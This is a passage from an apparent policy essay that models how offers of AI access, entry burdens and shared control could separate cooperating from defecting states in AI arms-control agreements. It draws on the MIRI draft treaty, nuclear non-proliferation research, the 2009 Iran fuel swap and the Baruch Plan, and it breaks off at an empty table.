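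Researchers disagree about how much of this record is due to the treaty. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* also discusses. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own analysis accounted for how readily each state commits to treaties in general and found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This partly answers von Stein's concern about selection. But a government that signs treaties readily can still want nuclear weapons, and so few countries are outside the NPT that there is little to compare its members with.

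An AI treaty that required equally little of states that join would probably attract a similar mixture. Most countries cannot train the largest models, so they would lose little by promising not to. Their signatures would be almost no evidence of whether the few countries that can train them intended to comply.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much more demanding terms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to every country. Members would accept several duties:

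- They would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total calculation that goes into training a model.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities under continuous monitoring.
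- They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and allow American and Chinese officials to interview scientists.
- They would protect whistleblowers who report violations, and offer them and their families asylum.

Scher and colleagues do not present these terms as a screen. They want every country inside, because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. The terms would still affect which governments wanted to join, and some of them fall much more heavily on a defector than others:

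| Term | What it costs a cooperator | What it costs a defector | How a defector might avoid the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | A lot if it leads in AI, little if it is far behind | The same, if it complies | Train in secret |
| Declaring chips | Some commercial and military secrecy | Any hidden site becomes a clear breach | Keep the site hidden |
| Asylum for whistleblowers | An occasional leak of secrets | A risk from everyone who knows about the project | Stop those people from leaving |
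| No chips for non-members | Most of the benefits of AI, if it refuses to join | Most of the benefits, plus hardware for racing | Make or smuggle chips |
| Force against states that race | Little, if it would not race alone | Its best alternative to joining | Join and race in secret |
| Giving up chips on withdrawal | Its AI industry, if it has to leave | The hardware it joined to get | Leave and refuse to hand them over |

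The cap on training sorts states mainly by how advanced they are. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so most countries had nothing of that size to give up. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their plan. A cooperator at the frontier would therefore give up more than a defector that was years behind, whereas a screen requires defectors to give up more.

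The duty to declare chips is better at screening out defectors. Without a register, inspectors who found an unknown data centre would have to work out what it was doing before they could accuse anyone. Once a state has submitted its register, leaving out a large cluster is a violation whatever the chips are used for. A cooperator loses some secrecy, but a defector must either give up its hidden site or risk an exposure that it could not explain away.

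Asylum for whistleblowers also hurts a defector more than a cooperator, since a large secret project needs many people and any of them might talk. The defector could sign the whistleblower rules and then ignore them at home, but it would have much less control over an engineer who reached another member's territory. An authoritarian cooperator would dislike this term too, because the same engineer could reveal secrets unrelated to AI. So the term might screen out some governments that are secretive but don't plan to cheat.

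The draft is more lenient in some of the places where a defector would be most likely to hide something. Inspectors get less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites. A challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the consent of every Executive Council member. At first the members would be the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues hope the lighter access will make the agreement easier to accept, and they expect both countries to keep using their own intelligence services. But membership would still demand the least from the United States and China, the two states whose intentions matter most.

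### Rewards, threats and the right to leave

The main reward for joining the MIRI agreement is permission to keep using AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access too. States that intend to comply and states that intend to defect both want chips, so this reward alone does not separate them.

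The draft is stricter about equipment for making chips. Even members could buy it only with the Executive Council's approval, and the Council would first consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose this vetting because they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, which would be mimicry.

A country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. In the running example, these threats could weaken the screen. Suppose they cut the defector's outside option from 8 to 1, because a state that races openly now expects to lose its data centres, and the cooperator's from 2 to 0, because it would lose access to chips. With k still at 4, the window shrinks from 6–12 to 4–5. An offer of 10 then attracts both states, and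 the defector complies only if inspectors have more than a one-in-three chance of catching it, so at 20% it joins and cheats.

Treating outsiders severely therefore means that the agreement has to constrain defectors instead of screening them out. This is reasonable if a defector is as dangerous outside the agreement as inside it, as Scher and colleagues believe. They also think that governments would lose interest in racing if they understood that superintelligence would probably destroy them too. In the example, this would make G negative, so a government would gain nothing by cheating. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and the agreement would have to survive governments that still thought they could win the race.

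The threat of bombing might well deter a small country with one large data centre. It is much less credible against China or the United States, so their outside options might hardly change.

A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. In principle, this withdrawal rule is one of the best terms for screening, because a defector that left would lose what it had joined to get. A cooperator has less reason to expect to leave, although it might worry about having to give up its AI industry if the agreement turned out badly.

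A state that leaves in order to race may keep its chips, however. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures would make the penalty for leaving much harder to avoid, but a cooperating state would have to trust its rival not to switch off its hospitals' computers during an unrelated dispute.

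Putting China in charge alongside the United States avoids the worst form of Kydd's dilemma, because neither of the main rivals is left outside to fear the group. But the two countries would then write the entry terms together, and each would probably resist any condition that threatened its own secret plans.

### Restricting trade with uncertified countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a milder arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would check whether each country's rules for civilian AI met common standards, and would certify the country as a whole instead of individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries.

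To join, a state must regulate its domestic AI industry, a burden that is probably similar for cooperators and defectors. The trade restrictions make refusal worse for both. If each type would lose 3 by staying out, the cooperator's outside option falls to −1 and the defector's to 5, and the window moves from 6–12 to 3–9. The window is as wide as before, but the leader can now attract a cooperator with a smaller offer. The old offer of 10 no longer screens out the defector, which would now rather join and comply than lose its trade. A leader that adds trade restrictions without reducing a generous offer may therefore let in the states it was trying to keep out.

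The losses from going without a certificate would vary by country. A small country that exports most of what it makes would find it very hard to go without one, whatever its intentions. A large country with a big home market and its own chip industry would find it easier, and such countries are also the most capable of racing.

Certification seems better suited to dangers that arise from commercial products. If an army trains a model in secret and never sells anything made with it, customs officials enforcing an import ban have nothing to stop. Its government could regulate civilian companies strictly, keep its certificate and go on buying chips for both them and the army.

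## Shared access: which benefits attract cooperators and not defectors

So far, access has been a single number, A. But an offer worth 10 could be a shipment of chips, an account with an AI model or a yearly payment, and a state that plans to cheat would find some of these much more useful than others.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues divide the benefits a leading AI state could share into resources for building AI, use of finished AI systems, and money. They write mainly about sharing with poorer countries, and expect sharing with a competitor to be riskier and politically harder.

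The resources a leader could share are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. It could hand over compute as physical chips or rent it out from data centres it controls. Renting gives the leader more control, because a cloud provider can reduce or stop a customer's access. The provider can also classify the jobs running on its machines to check that nobody is training a dangerous model.

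A developer can share a finished AI system by hosting it, which means running the model on its own computers and answering customers' requests. Hosting lets the developer restrict how customers use the model. It can instead release the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

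Money could mean cash, foreign aid paid for by taxes on AI profits, or shares in AI companies.

Dennis and colleagues do not rank these benefits by what a defector could do with them, but a rough order, from least to most useful for racing, might be:

| Benefit | What a cooperator gets | How a defector could use it to race | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tools for one purpose, such as reading medical scans | Better public services | Hardly at all, apart from spending the money it saves | Yes |
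| Supervised use of a general model that the leader hosts | Much of the economic value of AI | Get help with research, and train its own model on the answers | Yes |
| Money | Whatever it needs most | Pay engineers, build power stations, buy smuggled chips | Only future payments |
| Rented compute | The means to build its own AI services | Train a forbidden model, if it can disguise the job | Yes |
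| Chips | The same, without depending on a foreign data centre | Train in secret for as long as the chips last | Rarely |
| Weights and training methods of a leading model | Full control of that model | Adapt it for military use and build on it | No |

Money is the most debatable of these benefits. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may prefer cash to chips or model access of the same value, because they can spend it on anything. A defector would like cash for the same reason. If export controls work, cash buys few advanced chips, but a country with its own chip industry could turn it into hardware quite easily.

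The order also depends on who receives the benefit. Dennis and colleagues point out that compute is of limited use without engineers and data. A thousand chips would therefore bring a country with few AI researchers no closer to the frontier, while a rival a year behind could use them immediately. So a leader can share most safely with states that are least able to use the chips to catch up, whose intentions matter least.

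### When the benefit adds to the prize

So far, the prize from undetected cheating, G, has been fixed at 20. Suppose instead that a defector could gain 10 by cheating with hardware it already has, and that each unit of access adds 1 to that gain. G is still 20 if the offer is 10 units, but it rises to 30 if the offer is 20.

A leader might well make the larger offer if its rival seemed hesitant. Refusing is still worth 8 to the defector, but joining and complying is now worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the defector never refuses and the offer no longer screens it out. Cheating is worth 16 + 30(1 − q) − 40q, or 46 − 70q, where q is the chance of detection, so the defector cheats if q is below 0.43 and complies if it is above. The larger offer also makes cheating harder to deter, since a q of 0.33 was enough when the prize stayed at 20.

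Other benefits might add nothing to the prize, or might add two for each unit of access. The chance of detection that the leader needs would then be quite different:

| Added to the prize by each unit of access | q needed to screen out the defector with an offer of 10 | q needed to make it comply with an offer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A leader with weak inspections should therefore look for benefits that are worth a lot to a cooperator and add little to G. A hosted medical model is a much better candidate than a shipment of chips, even if the recipient would pay the same for either.

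Any shared benefit will probably strengthen a defector at least slightly. A government that gets free medical AI can move part of its health budget to its weapons laboratories. It can also use a hosted model's answers to train a rival model. Dennis and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train on data generated by other AI systems, and how much this favors those who already have powerful systems. A leader could limit the number of requests, but a cooperator with a large economy would need to make many.

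The ceiling of 12 applies even to a harmless benefit. To offer more without attracting defectors, the leader needs a benefit that a defector values less than a cooperator does. If access were worth 14 to the cooperator and 10 to the defector, the cooperator would join and get a payoff of 10, while the defector would get 6 by complying and would still prefer to refuse.

Hosted access to the leader's models might attract cooperators and not defectors. A government that expects to own a better model in two years gains less from borrowing one, and it may not want the leader to see what its scientists are asking. A share of the leader's AI profits might work the same way, because a state planning to overtake the leader's companies would be planning to destroy the value of its own shares. But the shares would also insure against losing the race, so a defector that doubted its chances might want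 them too.

The value of hosted access also depends on the alternatives. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their models in China as of January 2025. Supervised access would therefore have given Chinese users something new. But the best freely downloadable models were already fairly close to the best closed ones, and access is worth only the difference between the two to a government.

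Some technology is safe to give to any state. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The United States also gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. These benefits are as useful to an aggressive government as to a peaceful one, and they don't help either attack anyone. Accepting them therefore doesn't show whether a state is aggressive, but the giver can share them safely without knowing.

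### What happened to civil nuclear aid

Nuclear technology is the best historical test of benefits that increase what a state could gain by defecting. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", which would give countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The same bargain later became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Civilian and military nuclear technologies overlap. A country that wants nuclear electricity has to train physicists and engineers, who could also work on a bomb. Its reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium from the spent fuel. If the country enriches its own uranium for fuel, it can use the same technology to enrich uranium for weapons. It can explain nearly all of this as part of an energy programme.

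In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether aid had spread nuclear weapons. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for aid that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

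Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied a different source of help, the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, through which treaty members are rewarded for renouncing nuclear weapons. Using data on its projects since 1972, they found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter.

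Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* also found that transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology are an important cause of proliferation. The three studies disagree somewhat about how far a supplier can reduce the risk by choosing what to share. If fuel-cycle projects and sensitive transfers cause most of the proliferation, a supplier could avoid them and still offer substantial benefits. If Fuhrmann is right, the training courses are a problem too.

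A link between aid and weapons programmes could have two explanations. Aid may tempt governments that had no plans for a bomb, by making one cheaper to build when a threat appears, or governments that already want a bomb may seek out aid. As with the IMF's Article VIII, hidden intentions make it hard to tell the two apart statistically. Both should worry a supplier, because its aid would either turn cooperators into defectors or attract defectors from the start.

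India's first nuclear test, in 1974, fits the first explanation fairly well. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s for peaceful purposes. India lost a war with China in 1962, and China tested its own bomb two years later. Whatever Indian leaders had intended when they accepted the reactor, they already had it when they decided they wanted a nuclear device.

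### Why nuclear energy may also restrain

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is more optimistic. Miller found that countries generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to get them.

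Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that its political effects make building one harder. Foreign intelligence agencies pay attention as soon as a country announces that it wants reactors. They can learn from its purchases abroad, watch its known sites and scientists, and sometimes infiltrate the programme. The reactors usually come with inspections, and a country that depends on foreign nuclear suppliers has more to lose from sanctions.

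In the example's terms, an energy programme raises the prize but also raises the chance of detection, q, and the penalty, P. If a benefit adds two to the prize for each unit of access and the offer is 10, the leader needs a q above 0.40 to keep the defector out. If dependence on the leader's supplies raised the penalty from 40 to 60, a q of 0.31 would be enough, which is close to the figure for a benefit that adds half as much to the prize.

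Miller's results do not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because a country can get training or a research reactor without generating nuclear electricity. Also, so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance. But Miller shows that the technical overlap is only part of what determines whether a benefit is dangerous.

Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper developing countries' capacity to build weapons. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) argues that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that membership made it harder for them to seek a bomb later. A comparison of recipients and non-recipients could miss this benefit. A supplier might thus have helped a few recipients towards a weapon while strengthening the whole system. On this view, the aid helped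 constrain states but did not screen out defectors, since it attracted Iraq as well as Denmark.

The restraints Miller describes were also deliberate. Governments, especially the US government, worried from the beginning that reactors would spread nuclear weapons, and worked for decades to weaken that link. A leader in AI could not expect the same result just from making other countries dependent on it. It would have to work at restraint too, and hosting a model for a rival would make that easier than supplying chips, which the leader could neither monitor nor withdraw once they were in an unmarked warehouse. If the rival's hospitals and banks run on the hosted model, the leader has some view of how the rival uses it and can threaten to withdraw it.

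### The 2009 fuel swap with Iran

In October 2009 the United States, France and Russia, working with the IAEA, offered Iran fuel for a small research reactor in Tehran, a benefit that suited only peaceful aims. The reactor made medical isotopes and was running out of fuel. Iran also had about 1,500 kg of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use, which it could have enriched further to make enough material for a bomb.

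Under the proposal, Iran would send about 1,200 kg of the uranium abroad. Russia would enrich it to just under 20%, and France would make it into fuel for the Tehran reactor. The fuel would come back in a form that is hard to use in a weapon.

This offer was unusually well designed for screening. A government that wanted isotopes for its cancer patients would give up uranium it didn't urgently need, since it had no power station that could use it, while one that wanted the option of a bomb would give up most of its bomb material. In the running example, the swap would reduce the defector's prize instead of adding to it. If the prize fell to 5, an offer of 10 would keep the defector out even if inspectors had only a 7% chance of catching a cheat.

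Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in principle in Geneva on 1 October. Their government then refused to send the uranium abroad in one shipment, and asked to exchange it for finished fuel inside Iran. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

One could read Iran's refusal as a defector turning down an offer that would have taken away its option to build a bomb. A week before the Geneva meeting, the American, British and French leaders had revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom. Iran's counter-offer would also have kept the uranium in the country for the year or so that France needed to make the fuel.

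But a peaceful Iranian government would have had reasons to hesitate too. In the 1970s Iran had invested in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it expected. A government that remembered this might want to receive the fuel before giving up its uranium. President Ahmadinejad's domestic rivals, including some who favoured better relations with the West, also attacked the deal.

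Brazil and Turkey revived the swap in May 2010. Iran agreed to send 1,200 kg of uranium to Turkey within a month and wait up to a year for the fuel, which weakens the idea that it would never give up the uranium before receiving the fuel. But by then its stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, so it would have kept enough for a bomb. It also planned to keep enriching to nearly 20%. The United States and its partners rejected the deal, and the UN Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

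The quantity of uranium had not changed, but the offer had lost most of its ability to separate cooperators from defectors. An offer of AI access could become outdated in the same way. A leading state might ask a rival to hand over most of its advanced chips in return for access to hosted models, but after eight months of negotiation, the same number of chips might be less than half of what the rival owns.

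### The H200 chips China hardly bought

In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was a generation behind the company's best, to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. China did not have to limit its AI training in return.

Under the simple model, both types of government would want these chips. A cooperator could use them in its industries, and a defector could use them to race, since there was no agreement to break. Yet China placed few orders, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

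Chinese companies were renting so much compute abroad that lack of demand is a poor explanation. More likely, Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and did not want Chinese companies to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Each imported chip helped the company that bought it, but it also reduced the market for Chinese chips and made the next American ban more damaging.

An offer that the leader values at 10 may therefore be worth 5 to the other side. At 5, both the cooperator and the defector in the example refuse. The leader may then conclude that a government is a defector when it refused only because of its industrial policy.

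The H200 case also complicates the ranking of benefits by their appeal to defectors. Chips rank near the top because they can run without the leader's help. But a government that wants to build its own chip industry may see foreign chips as a source of dependence, and a patient defector might refuse them for that reason. Hosted models would create even more dependence, so they could be less attractive than chips.

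### Why a recipient might doubt the offer

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The interruption was short and did not break any AI agreement with another state. But it showed that Washington could withdraw an American company's permission to supply its best models within days, even when the company wanted to keep them on the market. A foreign government considering an offer of hosted access could hardly count on a promise that it would last ten years.

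Suppose the cooperator in the example thinks there is only a 50% chance that access will last, and that it gets nothing if access stops. The offer of 10 is then worth 5 to it, and after the burden of 4 it is left with 1, less than the 2 it gets by refusing. It would therefore refuse even if the leader planned to keep its word. To join, it needs to be at least 60% confident that access will last.

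Losing access could leave a recipient worse off than if it had never accepted. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promises after other countries had planned around them, leaving those countries more dependent than before. They also mention foreign aid, for which rich countries have long had a UN target of 0.7% of national income. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it.

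The leader could make up for the doubt by promising more. With a 50% chance of delivery, it would have to promise 12 to attract the cooperator. But if the access proved reliable, members would soon value it at close to 12. The defector would then have no reason to stay out, and might apply to join late.

The leader could instead offer something it cannot take back, such as chips or model weights. This would reassure a cooperator far more than a hosted model would, but it would also give a defector what it most wants. The leader's power to switch off hosted access protects it against a cheat but also makes an honest recipient afraid to rely on that access. A recipient might settle for hosted access if the leader could not switch it off alone because the recipient, or a body both sides trusted, also had a vote.

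## Joint governance: offering a share of control

A share of control gives a state a say in what other states, including the leader, do with AI, while a share of benefits gives it something to use, such as chips or a hosted model. The leader could offer a rival votes on when a joint project trains a larger model, or a veto over military use. It could let the rival's engineers work inside the project and watch what is built. It could also put chips in joint custody, in a data centre that neither side can run alone.

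Control usually has to be mutual, because a leader that gives its rival a vote on its training runs will want a vote on the rival's. A cooperator gains a lot from this exchange, because it worries about how the leader will use AI and has no secret plans to protect. A defector values its freedom of action, and it would have to let its rivals vote on the projects it hopes to beat them with.

Suppose that, in the running example, joint control is worth an extra 3 to the cooperator and lowers the defector's payoff by a further 3. The cooperator now joins if access is worth at least 3, and the defector prefers refusing to complying if it is worth less than 15. The window therefore widens from 6–12 to 3–15. With an offer of 10, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching a cheat instead of 30%, as long as the defector loses its freedom of action even when it cheats. Placing foreign staff in its main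 laboratories might achieve that. If the defector can keep a whole laboratory secret from them, the required chance rises back towards 30%.

### Joining to learn, delay or block

A defecting state can also benefit from a seat in a joint project. Its engineers could learn the leader's training methods and take them home. Its delegates could delay each training run by asking for more studies while its secret programme catches up. If decisions need everyone's consent, it could block any new rule that would constrain it.

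If these opportunities were worth 6 to the defector, joint control would leave it 3 better off instead of 3 worse off. The ceiling on access would fall from 15 to 9, so an offer of 10 would no longer keep the defector out. Better inspections would not raise that ceiling, because a member that stalls or votes no breaks no rule.

Both kinds of abuse have precedents. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, makes decisions by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. It also describes how the Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly developing biological weapons. The convention had no formal inspections, and the programme came to light only through people who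 had fled the country.

A veto over penalties is particularly dangerous. If the defector could use one to cut its penalty for cheating from 40 to 10, inspectors would need a 60% chance of catching it instead of 30%. A veto over how the joint project uses its AI doesn't have this effect and gives a cooperator most of the assurance it wants. Similarly, a leader could let a rival's staff check what a model is being used for without teaching them how to train one.

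### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this attempt for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The offer began with a report by Dean Acheson's State Department committee and a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

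President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country could veto.

Under the terms of Baruch's speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order:

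| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international Authority | National governments |
| What comes first | A treaty, then a survey of uranium and thorium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| What happens to American bombs | The US gives them up once controls work | The US destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | Broad access for the Authority's staff | Details to follow the ban |
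| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, plus Security Council action subject to a veto |

The order of the American stages mattered as much as their content. In the early stages, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits, while the United States gave up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then abandon the process, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

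Meanwhile the United States could go on making bombs. It had only 13 at the end of 1947, but about 50 a year later.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes why American officials wanted this order. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of science, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Acheson also saw the first stage as a test of other countries. The process would continue if they behaved well and stop if they showed bad faith.

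Acheson was therefore using the stages partly as a screen. The consultants disliked including them in the plan because it would imply that the United States distrusted the other countries, but they added a section on stages anyway. The more serious problem was that a Soviet government that feared an American attack could fail this test as easily as one that wanted to dominate Europe.

The Soviet government also had good reason to doubt the Americans. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control by mid-1946 and was continuing the talks for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant, to making substantial concessions.

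Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, which probably mattered less than he thought. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could act against it, and even go to war, regardless of the Security Council. That is true of war, but a veto could still have protected a violator from milder sanctions.

In late December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

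### Ambition or fear in Moscow

Plenty of evidence indicates that Stalin would not have accepted any real control. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not seem to fear an arms race, and he saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract American knowledge. Historians think he proposed the Soviet plan mainly for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

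The Soviet position on inspection also looks like that of a defector. In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Soviet delegates later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, which a government could allow while keeping a bomb programme secret, but Wu reports that they offered almost nothing on hidden plants.

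The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts the most direct evidence, a private conversation in October 1946. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. This is what one would expect from a state that refuses joint governance because it values its freedom of action.

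But a frightened government would want the same freedom. Inspectors who mapped Soviet mines and laboratories would also have produced a list of targets, and some American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union got a bomb. The Authority would have belonged to a United Nations in which the United States had far more allies than the Soviet Union. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in practice. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States would be allowed to keep making bombs through most of the transition.

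Stalin's papers leave it unclear whether better terms could have interested him. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and opposing all inspection was making his delegates look bad.

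Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The first remark suggests that Stalin was ambitious, but the second suggests that fear alone would have been enough to keep him building. Since an ambitious Soviet government and a fearful one would probably both have refused Baruch's terms, Truman could not tell from the refusal which he faced.

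Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. The Soviet Union would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as an existential threat. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union content to be the junior partner.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against treating AI like the atomic bomb. Private companies build most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, so a government that promises a share of control may first have to take control itself. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. That makes cooperators value a vote on a rival's AI more and defectors value freedom of action more.

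### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders worried that a working system would let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. Reagan said he would share the technology with them.

Reagan repeated the offer at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, where the two sides also discussed getting rid of their ballistic missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share its oil equipment or dairy machinery. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defence to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

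Reagan probably meant his offer to share the missile shield. But the shield did not exist yet, and a later president would have had to hand it over. American export controls also gave Gorbachev daily evidence that Washington withheld much less sensitive technology from the Soviet Union. Because the offer seemed so unlikely to be honored, a cooperator and a defector would both refuse it, and a refusal could not distinguish between them.

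Reagan was also offering a benefit, the finished technology, while Gorbachev was asking for a form of control, a limit on what the United States could test in the meantime. A promise to share the shield later would not protect the Soviet Union during the years when only the United States might have one.

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Each side destroyed its missiles over the next few years while the other's inspectors watched, so neither had to trust a promise about a technology that nobody had built. The better sequence was not the only reason for success, because Gorbachev had agreed before the signing to set missile defence aside.

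### Proposals for joint AI projects

Several researchers have proposed that countries build advanced AI together or supervise it through a common body. Their plans differ a lot in how much a defector would have to give up.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together. They would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it went well, and later bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. This order makes sense for building trust among allies, but a rival would be offered an agreement when the allied project was at its strongest. China might then see the project much as the Soviet Union saw the Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan.

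Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency to monitor how countries regulate AI, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose rules the agency has certified. The agency would begin with safety tests of new models and only later try out audits and inspections of data centres. A state that planned to defect would therefore face few checks at first, but it would benefit from joining only if it could get the chips before inspections began.

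*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two bodies that would share technology or research. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire leading AI systems and distribute them, particularly to countries that could not build their own. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, somewhat as the European laboratory CERN does for particle physics. The paper suggests, more speculatively, that developing AI together could give states a reason to accept common rules.

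Wasil and colleagues also point to a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis for a multinational consortium. This proposal is the closest to Baruch's Authority because the consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

| Proposal | Who holds control | What members surrender, and when | Would a defector find joining costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
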